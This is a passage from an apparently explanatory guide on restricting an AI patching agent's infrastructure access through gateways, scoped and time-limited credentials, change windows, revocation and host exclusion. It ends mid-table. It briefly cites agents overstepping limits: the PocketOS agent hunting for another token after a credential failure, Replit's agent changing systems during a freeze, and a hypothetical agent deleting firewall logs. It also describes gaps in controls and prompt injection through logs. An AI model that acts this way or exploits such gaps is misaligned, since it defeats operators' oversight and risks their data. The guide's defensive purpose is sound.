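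The gateway must also be the only route to the infrastructure. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network route to the Kubernetes API server, so it has to go through the gateway. He and Yu's guarantee likewise depends on the infrastructure accepting changes only from their trusted service. A gateway would have given PocketOS little protection, because the agent could still have called Railway directly.

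### What read-only access exposes

Read access can turn into write access. Kubernetes uses the same operation, `get`, to retrieve a stored password and a harmless setting, so a careless "read-only" role may let an agent read every password in the part of the cluster it covers. Some of those passwords will permit changes. Podala Narasimha excludes stored secrets from agents' roles for this reason. Passwords also end up in logs, so the tools that return logs should remove them first.

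Personal data is a separate problem, because the harm happens as soon as the wrong person sees it. Maiti warns that an agent with access to a clinical database can return patient records in answer to an ordinary question. Maiti recommends limiting which rows and columns the agent can read, and logging its queries. Operations work has the same problem on a smaller scale. In an example from He and Yu, an agent exports diagnostic logs to resolve an outage and leaks customers' details with them.

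The patching agent needs only the error rate, so the operator can give it a tool that returns that number instead of the logs the monitoring system uses to calculate it. This works for any routine check where the operator knows in advance what the agent needs to find out. An agent looking for the cause of an unfamiliar fault may need the logs themselves, and then the operator has to rely on removing sensitive details from them.

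The damage also depends on where the agent can send what it reads. An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can communicate with the outside world, according to a test popularised by the programmer Simon Willison and used by Podala Narasimha. Removing any one of these greatly limits what an attacker can do. But if another company hosts the model, everything in the agent's context goes to that company during normal operation. Network rules cannot block that connection without stopping the agent, so anything the agent is allowed to read may leave the organisation.

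### Choosing permissions for each task

A role has to include every permission its holder might need over several months, so most of those permissions go unused on any given day. Companies accept this for employees because changing a person's permissions for every task would take too long. An agent's task usually arrives as text, which software can read. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could use that text to choose each task's permissions.

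Noyan used 600 synthetic requests for six departments of an invented company. Each request had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An independent expert's labels agreed with these almost perfectly. Each permission had a risk weight of one, two or three, and the 15 weights totaled 31.

The system grants a permission only if the department's role includes it and a classifier predicts that the task needs it. Fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless the department's work calls for both. Noyan tested three classifiers on 100 of the requests. The first was RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the other 500. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples, and the third was a simple baseline that used word frequencies.

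| Result on 100 test tasks | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied at least one necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average risk weight of unnecessary permissions | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

Haiku granted permissions more readily than RoBERTa-large. Noyan preferred RoBERTa-large for a security gate, and for the full system chose a setting that required more confidence before granting any permission. This reduced the average unnecessary weight to 0.53, but 21% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed.

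Noyan then compared the system with an agent that always has all 15 permissions. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the total risk weight, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. The role limits added the extra 0.2 percentage points by taking permissions away from two tasks that needed them, which raised the share of tasks lacking a needed permission to 23%.

The 84.4% reduction is measured against a baseline of all 15 permissions. Many companies already limit permissions by role, so role limits are a fairer baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the weight that remained after role limits, which is still a large reduction. But the measure also counts wrongly removed permissions as reductions, so a system that refused every permission would score 100% and complete no task that needed one.

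The 23% matters more to anyone running such a system, because nearly one task in four would fail or stop to ask for more access. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for enforcing these decisions in a company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be left without enough access, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were necessary, had to be at least 0.90 when averaged across the 15 kinds. No setting met both conditions.

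The fixed rules removed nothing beyond what the role limits and classifier had already removed. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, to see how they would perform if an attacker got past it. In that test, the rules cut the risk weight of three departments' roles by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would not have used both halves of the forbidden pair. The rules blocked them because the department's role contained both. Noyan suggests checking the combinations while the agent works instead, but has not tested this.

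Database access accounted for 34% of the risk weight that the classifier granted unnecessarily, the largest share. Noyan attributes this to the permission covering both harmless and sensitive data, and proposes splitting it. A better classifier would not help much if it could only grant access to all of a database or none of it.

Like a written change request, the method suits patching better than fault-finding, because nobody can tell from "find out why the site is slow" which permissions the agent will need. Letting the task description determine the permissions is also risky. All 600 requests were legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker altered the description. Outsiders can write that text if customers' support tickets become tasks for the agent. The patching agent does the same job every month, so its operator can avoid both problems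 by writing a short list of permissions by hand.

### How far a withheld credential protects

Noyan argues that a credential withheld from the start "cannot be misused", however well the agent reasons, and expects this to remain true as agents become more capable. Unlike good behaviour, a missing permission does not depend on the model making the right choice. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid using more authority than its task required. In their selected training run, the rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. An agent that performs thousands of tasks would still make such errors, and Tu and Tu say that training does not replace permission gates.

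Software that checks each action also misses some excessive ones. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether an action by an agent's add-on exceeds what the user's task requires. The tool found 93.10% of the excessive actions in its test. A database can reject the agent's credential without any check of what the task requires.

Withholding one credential protects the system only if the agent cannot find another that does the same thing. A more capable agent is more likely to find a forgotten key and work out what it gives access to. Before relying on a narrow credential, the operator should search everything the agent can read, including backups and old configuration files, for other credentials.

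The other gap is harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can forbid arguments known to be harmful but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. A patching agent with perfectly scoped credentials could install a genuine update that breaks the application on all 40 hosts, and every request would pass because the agent is allowed to install updates.

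An agent's actions can also be harmful in combination, even when each is reasonable on its own. In an example from He and Yu, an agent opens a firewall, expands a role, rolls back a service and exports its logs, each for a plausible reason. Together these steps could expose private data. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

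A gateway can handle the simplest harmful combinations of requests by counting. For example, it could refuse to let the agent restart a second application host until the first is healthy, or stop the agent after three failed repairs of the same service. Counting does not help when a single request is harmful on its own.

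## When should the agent's credentials work?

Even a narrowly scoped credential can stay valid longer than the job needs. Badman and Kosinski (2026), in *What is just-in-time access?*, divide least privilege into scope (what a user can reach) and time (how long the user can reach it). Their example is an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time.

Just-in-time access grants a permission only when a person or program needs it, and sets its end time at the start. Approval doesn't have to involve a person. Badman and Kosinski, who write for IBM, a seller of such software, expect a policy to approve most requests from programs, because some programs make thousands a day. A just-in-time system could therefore give the agent a token at 4 a.m. on a Sunday if a task arrived then. An attended change window also requires that the agreed period has started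 and that a named operator is there.

### One Tuesday night

On the invented fleet, the agent patches the 12 test hosts on Monday and the 44 production hosts it can reach on Tuesday. Tuesday's window could go like this:

1. In the afternoon, with the updates running well on the test hosts, the change authority approves a record that lists the hosts, the updates, the start and end times, the credential and the operator.
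2. At 21:50 the operator signs on and checks that the latest backups are complete.
3. At 22:00 a workflow outside the agent checks that the record has approval and that the window has begun. It then issues the write credential to the policy gateway.
4. The agent patches one host at a time while the operator watches.
5. After each host, the gateway checks the installed version and the error rate before it accepts a request for the next one.
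6. At 02:00, or earlier if the work is done, the workflow disables the credential.
7. The operator tries a harmless write with that credential, such as reinstalling a package that a host already has, and confirms that it fails. The operator then checks for open sessions and closes the record.

Only the write credential needs to be limited to the change window. The agent can keep a read credential all week and use it to list outdated packages and draft the next plan.

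The last step, ending the session, is easy to skip because people are tired by then. The remote maintenance rules in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* tell an organisation to approve and monitor sessions and to end them when the work is complete. A further control tells it to verify that the connections have ended. An archived security requirement, STIGAView's *The operating system must terminate all sessions and network connections*, explains that an attacker may hijack a session left open.

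Ben Forrester of Red Hat, a software company, published a worked example of most of these steps in July 2026. It connects ServiceNow, where many organisations keep their change records, to Ansible, Red Hat's tool for running jobs on many machines. When an approved record reaches its start time, ServiceNow starts an Ansible job that adds a small file to each target host. The file lets a named account use `sudo`, the Linux command for running other commands as an administrator. At the end time, a second job deletes the file. Ansible can then write the results into the change record for auditors.

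Forrester's example is for automation in general and has no attending operator or final test. Its sample code limits how long access lasts but hardly limits its scope. The code permits every command without a password, and if the change record names no target, the job runs on every host that Ansible manages. On the invented fleet, that could include the backup hosts. The sample is probably only a sketch, since Forrester also recommends limiting the privilege to the systems in the change request, but people do copy sample code.

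The job that deletes the file can also fail. Patching often ends with a reboot, and a host restarting at 02:00 could miss the deletion and keep the privilege until somebody noticed. Forrester lists the removal of access after a failed job among the questions to answer before using the design in production. A credential with a built-in expiry is safer in this respect because it stops working without anyone having to remove it.

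Ansible needs permanent administrative rights to write the file, so the company still has a standing credential. That is reasonable if Ansible is inside the trust boundary. The agent may draft a change record, but it must not be able to approve one or start the job that grants access.

### What survives when access closes

The workflow could end the agent's access by disabling its account, letting its certificate or token expire, removing its role or closing its network route. The table lists what each method leaves in place. Its entries on scheduled jobs and new keys are inferences from how each method works.

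| Method | Open sessions | Cached tokens | Scheduled jobs | Keys the agent created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the account | Often continue | May work until they expire | May still run | Work if they belong to another account |
| Let the credential expire | Depends on the software | Stop working at expiry | Still run | Work until their own expiry, if any |
| Remove the role | Lose their rights on AWS; a running `sudo` command continues | Lose their rights within minutes on AWS | Still run if they use another account | Work if they belong to another account |
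| Close the network route | May continue while in use | Work by any other route | Still run on the host | Work by any other route |

Disabling an account mainly prevents new logins. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* gives separate steps for disabling a user's sign-in, stopping the user's portal session and blocking a role already in use. On Linux, locking an account's password does not by itself prevent login with a cryptographic key, the method most automation uses.

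Tokens expire on their own, so nobody has to revoke them when the change window closes, but their lifetime has to match the window. Role sessions on Amazon Web Services (AWS) last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it, according to the AWS security blog. If the window closes at 02:00, a token issued at 01:55 with the default lifetime would work until 02:55. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives 15 minutes as the shortest lifetime, so the agent would have to get its last token by 01:45.

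When a credential expires, some systems close connections that are already open and others leave them running. *Let connections continue when node keys expire* explains that a device on the private-network service Tailscale normally drops off the network when its key expires. The ledger software discussed in the forum thread *Does the Ledger API server disconnect sessions that have expired credentials?* leaves the channel open, although new calls with the old credential fail. An operator has to find out which kind of system the agent is using.

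Removing a role works well on AWS because AWS checks permissions at every request. Tokens the agent already holds stop working, usually within a few minutes. However, some resources have their own access rules, such as a storage bucket that names the agent as an allowed user, and access through those rules needs to be blocked separately.

AWS also has a button for revoking active sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, it blocks sessions that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. An agent that can still request the role could therefore regain access about half a minute later. The block also does not affect a user's long-term keys.

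On Linux, `sudo` checks its rules when a command starts, so if the agent opens an administrator's command line at 01:59, deleting Forrester's file at 02:00 will not close it. By contrast, Delinea's *Securing Local AI Agents* describes a Windows control that can terminate the privileged programs when the approved period ends.

Closing the network route can be slow. AWS's usual firewall rules, called security groups, track open connections and let them continue after a rule changes. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, an idle connection times out by default after 350 seconds on most of the newest machines and after five days on the others. A connection in use could last longer. A network access control list, another kind of filter, cuts connections at once. This behavior varies by provider. Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take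 Effect* says that a change to the inbound rules applies to existing connections, while a change to the outbound rules does not.

Teleport, a company that sells access software, issues short-lived certificates and does not revoke them in the traditional way. Teleport's *Revoking Access* explains that an administrator can instead lock a user, role or server, which ends existing sessions and blocks new ones.

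None of this removes a job that the agent has scheduled on a host. The agent might sensibly schedule a service restart for 04:00, when few customers are awake, and the host would run it two hours after the window closed, with nobody watching. An agent with the full rights in Forrester's sample could also create a second account, or a second file like the first, and the closing job would delete only the first file. The patching agent's narrower credential doesn't allow any of these actions. For an agent with broader rights, the operator can list the accounts, keys and scheduled jobs before and after the window and compare the lists.

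The simplest arrangement for the fleet is for the gateway to refuse every write outside the change window. The agent never holds the real credential, so it cannot keep a copy. A command already running on a host when the window closes would continue, and the operator would have to look for it.

### Why a freeze in a prompt is only a request

An operator could also put "make no changes before Tuesday at 22:00" in the agent's prompt. This makes an early write request less likely, but if the model generates one anyway, the credential still works and the change goes through, as happened during Replit's freeze.

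A request made with a disabled credential fails however the model interpreted the prompt. The same is true of a request blocked by a gateway that checks the time, if the gateway uses its own clock and not a time supplied by the agent. Delinea makes a similar point about its own controls, which treat an agent as a program and work without interpreting what it is doing.

It is still worth telling the agent that the window is closed and that it should stop. An agent that doesn't know about the window will see only an unexplained error, and may look for a way round it. The PocketOS agent, for example, began searching for another token after a credential mismatch. It is also worth making sure that the agent can't find another key if it ignores the instruction.

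### How much risk a window removes

A company that opens a two-hour window every week leaves the write credential live for 2 of the week's 168 hours, or about 1.2%. The risk falls by less than 98.8% because it is not spread evenly over the week. The agent can make a mistake only when it is working, and it does nearly all its work inside the window.

Let *w* be the share of the original risk that comes from the agent's work. The rest comes from misuse at other times, for example by a thief or by an agent that someone has started without permission. If the company moves all the work into the window, and the other misuse was equally likely at any hour, then

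*remaining risk = w + (1 − w) × 2/168*

The window removes 49% of the risk if work accounts for half of it, but only 10% if work accounts for 90%. The 10% figure may be more accurate for an operations agent, because in all five accidents described earlier, the agent was doing something a person had asked for. However, a collection of agent accidents will leave out stolen keys.

Prompt injection mostly belongs in *w* too. A planted log line does no harm while the agent has no write credential, but it can stay in the log until the agent gets one on Tuesday.

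The formula assumes that the work is as dangerous inside a change window as it was before. Having an operator there should make it safer, but squeezing a week's changes into two hours could make it more dangerous, especially if the agent starts patching ten hosts at a time to finish by the deadline.

For stolen credentials, the benefit depends on whether the company issues a new credential for each window or switches the old one back on. Badman and Kosinski report that 32% of the incidents IBM's response team handled in a year involved the abuse of valid accounts, and that companies took about 246 days to contain a breach involving stolen credentials. These figures cover all kinds of accounts, and IBM has an interest in them, but they suggest that a thief often has plenty of time. A weekly two-hour window opens 35 times in 246 days, so a thief with a copy of a key that is switched back on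 each time would have about 70 hours of write access.

If the company issues a new key every week, a stolen key stops working when its window closes. Badman and Kosinski describe two ways to do this. A password vault can lend out an administrator account and change its password when the session ends, or the system can create an account for one task and delete it afterwards. Their third model, temporary elevation, gives an existing account extra rights for a limited time. Forrester's example uses temporary elevation, so a thief with the account's login details could wait for the next approved change to use the extra rights.

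### What presence requires

Microsoft distinguishes attended from unattended agents in its guidance for Windows 365 for Agents, a service that gives agents their own cloud computers. An unattended agent completes the whole task alone, while an attended one can hand control to a person or wait for an approval, though nobody has to watch it the rest of the time. Microsoft lists patching as a use for unattended agents, and sensitive or high-risk operations as a use for attended ones.

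Microsoft recommends running agents unattended when the work is predictable and an error would do little damage. Patching is predictable enough, but an error on the 40 application hosts could take the shop offline, so it makes more sense for the invented company to divide the work by host. On Monday the agent can patch the test hosts unattended, with a credential that works only on those hosts. Microsoft warns that unnecessary attendance causes delays and takes up staff time, which is a good reason not to require it for the test hosts. Somebody should be present on Tuesday, when the agent patches the application hosts.

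Watching is only useful if the operator understands each request and its result, and can stop the agent without asking anyone. Being on call, asleep at home with a phone alarm, is useful but doesn't count as watching. NIST similarly requires human maintenance staff who lack the necessary authorisation to be supervised by someone with both the access rights and the technical competence. The agent must also work slowly enough for the operator to follow. An operator can keep up with one host every five minutes, but not with ten at a time.

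Software can enforce part of this. Teleport's *joining sessions* describes "moderated sessions", which cannot start until at least one other person has joined. In one mode, a moderator can see the output and can pause or end the session, but cannot type into it. According to Teleport's *moderated sessions*, the software ends the session by default if the moderator leaves, but can instead pause it until someone suitable returns. An agent's session could use the same controls, though these show only that somebody is connected, not that they are paying attention.

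Neither ending nor pausing the agent's session when the operator leaves is ideal for patching. Ending it may interrupt an installation. Pausing it stops the input and output but may not stop a command already running on the host. An operator whose home internet connection drops also counts as having left. The gateway could let the agent finish the current host and then refuse to let it start another. If the operator plans to leave, a second named operator should join first.

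### Unfinished work at closing time

If the workflow disables the credential in the middle of an installation, the agent may be unable to finish the update or undo it. The gateway therefore needs a latest start time as well as a closing time. Suppose a bad patch takes 15 minutes from the start of the installation to show up, and undoing it takes up to ten more. If the closing time is 02:00, the agent must not start on a host after 01:35.

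Patching 44 hosts at five minutes each means the last one starts at exactly 01:35, so the plan has no slack. If an early host takes 20 minutes longer than expected, the last four have to wait for another night. Before approving the change, the team should find out whether the application can run with some hosts on the old version.

The gateway can also close in two stages. From 01:35 it rejects new installations but still accepts restarts and requests to restore the previous version. From 02:00 it rejects everything. If a host is still broken, the operator repairs it by hand from their own account, which the deadline doesn't affect.

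Staff will be under pressure to give the agent another half hour instead. Forrester lets each organisation decide whether a job that overruns should stop, continue or trigger an exception process. An extension can leave the agent running unattended with a credential meant for attended work, because the operator who agreed to stay until two may go home at half past two. Otherwise, an occasional extension does little harm. Even if every two-hour window ran to three hours, the credential would be live for only 1.8% of the week.

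Someone other than the operator should therefore approve any extension, with a new end time and a named person who will stay. If the team needs an extension most weeks, it should book longer windows or patch fewer hosts in each. If the agent finishes early, at one, the operator can end its access then. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* says that customers can likewise end an outside provider's access before the approved time runs out, for example because the work is already complete.

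### Break-glass access

Systems also fail on days when no window is open. If attackers start exploiting a newly discovered flaw on a Thursday, waiting until Tuesday leaves systems exposed. The team can usually open an extra attended window under the organisation's existing process for emergency changes, with a quick decision and a later review.

Break-glass access is for cases where even a quick decision would take too long, such as when production fails overnight and no approver answers. Badman and Kosinski say that the logging, time limit and alert keep this access from becoming "a permanent back door". The time limit should not depend on someone remembering to enforce it. The NIST control text in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* calls for emergency accounts to be removed or disabled automatically after a set period.

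NIST makes an exception for accounts of last resort, such as those used when the network is down. These accounts stay available and have no automatic end date, according to the text on STIGViewer. They must stay available because the system that would issue a temporary credential may be the one that has failed, as would happen on the invented fleet if the identity host broke.

Teleport's *Configuring Break-Glass SSH Access for Disaster Recovery* describes an emergency login that works even when Teleport's own software is down. But the login bypasses Teleport's session recordings and audit log, so the company loses the logging that break-glass access is supposed to have. Anyone who can read the emergency certificates can also get into every machine set up to accept them. The hosts should therefore send their own records of these logins to the log host, and the certificates must be stored where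 the agent cannot read them.

A person, not the agent, should decide when to use emergency ("break-glass") access. If the agent could declare an emergency, an attacker could trick it into declaring one by planting a line in the logs. The operator can use the emergency access to make the repair, or can enable the agent's credentials for a short time and watch it work. The second option is useful when the agent already has more information about the fault than an operator who has just woken up.

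Break-glass access can become the normal route because it is quicker than asking for approval. Someone uses it for a real outage, then for a fault that would probably have become an outage, then for a restart that could have waited. Suppose a team with a two-hour weekly window also uses break-glass access three times a week, for four hours each time. Its write credential then works for 14 hours a week, or 8.3% of the time, and 12 of those hours had no prior approval, even though the official policy still describes a two-hour window. Badman and Kosinski give no figures for how often this happens, but a company can easily count its own cases if every use raises an alert.

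Someone who did not use the emergency access should review each case the next working day. Forbidding repeated use is rarely the best response, since staff may have no other way to keep the service running. If most cases are restarts of the same checkout service, the company can authorise that restart in advance, with a credential that permits nothing else, and keep emergency access for emergencies.

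## Which machines should be excluded from automation?

The agent should have no access to some machines, even during an attended window, because the company will need them if the other limits on the agent fail. People can still automate work on an excluded host with ordinary scripts that they have read and that run under a different account.

A host should be excluded if it meets any of these criteria:

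- The company needs it to recover from a mistake.
- It grants or removes access.
- It keeps the record of what happened.
- It can stop the agent, or lets an operator in when the normal route is broken.
- Its failure could injure people.

A machine's importance alone is not enough reason to exclude it from automation. The invented company's 40 application hosts bring in all of its revenue, but a team with intact backups and logs can rebuild them.

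The injury criterion matters most for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies advise in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they are unreliable and can make up plausible information. For control in general, the agencies ask only that companies limit what AI does without a human in the loop. Exclusion is stricter, and makes sense where one wrongly approved command could hurt someone.

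### The 60 hosts

| Machines | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 test hosts | Patch them unattended | A failure affects no customers |
| 40 application hosts | Patch them while an operator watches | The team can rebuild them |
| 4 database hosts | Patch them one at a time, with approval; no login to the data | The team can restore them from backups that the agent cannot reach |
| 2 backup hosts | Nothing | Recovery depends on them |
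| 1 identity host | Nothing | Whoever controls it can create new credentials or lock everyone out |
| 1 log host | Nothing | It holds the evidence |
| Policy gateway and management consoles, outside the 60 | Nothing | The operator needs them to stop the agent or reach a broken host |

None of the 60 machines controls physical equipment, so the injury criterion excludes none of them. It would exclude some machines at a hospital or a water company.

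The database hosts are the hardest to decide on. They hold the data whose loss would hurt the company most, but they meet none of the criteria for exclusion as long as the backups are safe. The patching agent needs write access to install updates on these hosts, but it doesn't need an account in the database software. Without one, it can't read or delete a customer's order through that software. A faulty update could still damage the data, so each host needs an approval and a fresh backup before it is updated. An agent that investigates faults should have read-only access to the databases and leave any fix to a person.

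If the company has never restored a backup, it doesn't know whether it can, so it should make the databases read-only for every agent until it has tried. The operator would then have to patch eight hosts by hand instead of four, but Tuesday's plan would have 20 more minutes of slack.

*Letting Claude Code Build the Servers* describes how an agent helped an administrator who runs a rack of about a dozen physical servers replace about 15 production machines in little more than a week. These included two VPN gateways and the bastion, the machine through which administrators log in to the others. The administrator estimates that the job would once have taken a team months. The administrator approved changes before they ran. Two cutovers went wrong, but the account mentions no lockout.

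The criteria would exclude those gateways and the bastion, because the administrator would need them to repair anything else. One successful week is not much evidence that the risk is small. But much of the time saved came from building new machines, which nobody depends on until they are in service. An agent could build the new bastion, and a person could then remove the agent's access, check the machine and switch over to it.

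### Separating backups and logs

PocketOS lost access to its backups because they were on the same volume as its data. Moving backups to another machine is not enough if production hosts hold a credential that can delete old copies, because an agent controlling one of those hosts could use it. Instead, the backup host can fetch the data from production itself, or production hosts can hold a credential that can only add new copies. A backup host that fetches the data holds credentials for every machine it copies, which is another reason to keep the agent away from it.

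Backups also copy mistakes. If the agent damages a table on Tuesday and nobody notices until Friday, the copies from Wednesday and Thursday contain the damage. The company has to keep copies for longer than it usually takes to notice a fault.

Logs need similar protection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical patching agent that can write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The paper recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

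On the invented fleet, each host sends its log lines to the log host as it writes them. An agent that took over an application host could delete the local copy, stop sending lines or send false ones, but it could not remove lines the log host had already received. The log host should raise an alert if a host stops sending lines. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for agents that defend networks, goes further and recommends a one-way channel for evidence when an agent can take high-impact actions.

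The agent may still need facts from excluded hosts, such as whether last night's backup finished. CISA encourages companies to push data out of a protected network so that an AI system needs no standing access to that network. The backup host can publish a short status message in the same way.

### Enforcing an exclusion

An operator can enforce exclusion in four places. The agent has no account on the excluded host, and no key available to the agent or the gateway opens it. The firewall blocks connections from the agent to the host. The operator also leaves the host out of the automation inventory, the list of machines on which the company's automation tool runs its jobs. If somebody later adds a key by mistake, the firewall still blocks the agent.

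The 56 other hosts still have to send logs to the excluded ones and check logins with them, so the firewall should allow those two services and block everything used for administration. Someone also has to check every machine, since Maiti found that the healthcare company had applied security controls to some of its agents' machines and missed others.

A list of forbidden hosts in the prompt is much weaker, because it is only a request, like a freeze in a prompt. The administrator with the rack therefore adds scripts that block commands matching a forbidden pattern. According to the same account, though, lists of forbidden things have gaps. A ban on `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, still allows `find -delete`, and the blocking scripts have the same weakness. A host can also have a name, an alias and several addresses, so a rule that blocks `backup-1` may not block its address.

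A list of permitted hosts is safer than a list of excluded ones, because the agent can't access a new machine until somebody adds it. But ASD's ACSC warns that an outdated list can give an agent access nobody intended. A listed address that once belonged to a test host might now belong to a backup host.

Removing a host from the inventory affects only jobs that use the inventory. In one of the rack's failed cutovers, the administrator had moved a service to a new cluster, but ordinary failover software could still reach the old cluster and switched back to it. Cutover procedures now include making the old cluster unreachable over the network.

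### Indirect routes

An operator who excludes a host from automation also has to keep the agent out of any system that controls that host, because the agent can otherwise change the host without connecting to it. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* sets out the clean source principle, which requires everything that a system's security depends on to be as trustworthy as the system itself. Petri, a trade publication, explains that these dependencies include anything that controls the system, even indirectly.

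| Route | How the agent could use it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | Delete backup files from an application host that uses the same storage system | Storage that only the backup hosts can write to |
| Configuration management | Edit a shared settings file that a tool then applies to every host | A separate set of files and a separate inventory |
| Hypervisor | Delete or copy a virtual machine from outside | Physical machines that the agent does not manage |
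| Common administrator key | Find a copy of the key on a host that it patches | A different key for excluded hosts |

*Giving an LLM the keys to my Proxmox cluster (carefully)* describes an agent that inspects a home cluster of four physical machines, each running a hypervisor, the software that lets one machine host several virtual machines. The owner tries to limit each action to one physical machine and never to give the agent an unrestricted administrator's command line over the whole cluster. This reduces the damage from any one mistake, but if the backup server runs on the affected machine, a single action could still destroy the backup server.

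Configuration management is easier to overlook because the agent may need only permission to edit a text file, and the tool then makes the change with its own legitimate credentials. Microsoft warns that attackers who take over management and security tools can immediately use them against the critical systems where those tools run.

SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) claims that companies constantly violate the principle. SpecterOps has an interest in saying so because it promotes software that finds such violations, but operators can check the claim on their own systems.

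### A test for the operator

The test should assume that an attacker fully controls the agent and the 56 hosts it patches. The agent's narrow credential makes this unlikely, but the exclusions exist in case that credential fails.

1. From the agent's own account, try to connect to each excluded host by name and by address. Repeat this from one host of each kind. Only log delivery and login checks should get through.
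2. Try every key that the agent or the gateway can use. Every login should fail.
3. Ask the automation tool for a dry run on "all hosts", which shows what would change without changing it. No excluded host should appear.
4. For each excluded host, list everything that can change it, including its storage, hypervisor, configuration tool and administrators. Then list everything that can change those, and continue until only people are left.
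5. Put a dummy backup on a backup host and ask a colleague to delete it using only the access assumed for the attacker.

The lists from step 4 can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives control of B. The exclusion holds if no chain of arrows leads from the agent to the host. Suppose the diagram contains this chain:

*agent → application host → shared storage → backups*

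The backup host could pass the first three steps because it refuses every connection and login, yet the agent could still delete its files. Moving the backups to separate storage prevents this.

The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the network, the storage or the automation tool. Podala Narasimha says that overlapping policies in his own design could still gradually diverge, and that their consistency needs testing too.

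### Declaring the conditions for automation

Exclusion depends only on the machine, but the safety of an action can also depend on circumstances. In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Kang and colleagues adapt the idea to agents that defend networks:

*ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P*

*A* stands for kinds of asset, *T* for periods of time, *D* for levels of data sensitivity and *P* for permitted responses. The product contains every combination of the four, and the organisation authorises only some of them. For example, it could authorise the patching agent to install a patch on an application host on Tuesday night but not on Monday. No authorised combination would include an excluded host.

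Kang and colleagues illustrate the need for such limits with a hypothetical scenario. A company lets an agent revoke every user's credentials if it detects an attack. During maintenance, the clocks on some machines drift. Many login systems require a one-time code calculated from a shared secret and the current time, usually in steps of 30 seconds. A clock that is off by two minutes is four steps out, so the system may reject valid codes. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and locks everyone out before alerting a person.

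This did not happen to a real company, and Kang and colleagues describe their evaluation as analytic rather than a measurement of deployed systems. It shows how the failure could occur, but not how often. They recommend removing mass revocation from the agent's authority, requiring two people to approve it, and making the agent stop or only give advice when maintenance is under way or the clocks are out of sync. The agent could still propose milder measures, such as slowing down login attempts.

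On the invented fleet, excluding the identity host would prevent this lockout whatever the agent concluded about the failed logins. It would also ensure that the agent couldn't lock out the operator, who needs to log in to stop it. Declared conditions are more useful for hosts the agent does manage, and they differ between agents. For example, the patching agent should work on Tuesday night, but a defensive agent should only advise then, because maintenance can look like an attack.

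A condition also needs a reliable signal. The agent in the scenario had no signal that maintenance was under way, so in the worked example that accompanies the definition, an agent can only give advice when information about planned changes is missing or out of date. Kang and colleagues would also let some signals widen an agent's authority, for instance by allowing it to isolate a production machine during a severe ransomware attack. That is riskier, because an attacker who can fake those signals could make the agent take production offline. No signal should give an agent access to an excluded host.

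### Keeping excluded hosts up to date

People have to maintain the excluded hosts, and they tend to put off dull work. An identity host six months behind on updates may be in more danger from outside attackers than it would be from a supervised agent. The administrator with the rack also worries that machines outside the common code become special cases and that manual changes make the written record wrong.

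Staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails, according to CISA. CISA gives no measurements of this loss, but operators do get less practice. An operator who used to patch 60 hosts a month and now patches only the four excluded hosts each month goes from 720 patches a year to 48.

These are good reasons to keep the list short, but they don't justify letting the agent manage the identity host. If patching a host by hand takes 20 minutes, one person can manage four hosts in 80 minutes a month. Twenty hosts would take six hours and 40 minutes, and somebody would soon start skipping them. The operator can also patch the four with a reviewed script, stored in a separate repository and run with a key that the agent can't reach. That keeps the written record accurate, though it gives the operator less practice at typing the commands.

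After an accident, the most important skills are restoring a backup and getting into a machine through its console. The team can practise both on a test host every few months. It should also record how long each security update takes to reach the excluded hosts and compare that with the rest of the fleet. If the excluded hosts are falling behind, they need a named owner and a deadline.

A company too small for this can pay a provider to run its backups, logins and log storage. The provider then patches the machines, but the company still has to deny the agent access to the company's account with the provider.

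## Which actions should a human approve, and how well do people review them?

The agent can change the 56 hosts that are not excluded, and the operator must decide which changes need a person's approval. Asking about every action only works if people keep reading the requests, even though it seems the most cautious policy.

### Sorting actions by risk

How much review an action needs depends mostly on whether someone can undo it, how much it affects and whether it touches production. Restarting one test host needs no approval, while deleting the customer database is so dangerous that approval alone may not be enough protection. Most operations work falls between these two.

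Podala Narasimha sets out rules for agents on Kubernetes, using the division into tools that observe, propose or act and adding a separate row for deletions:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
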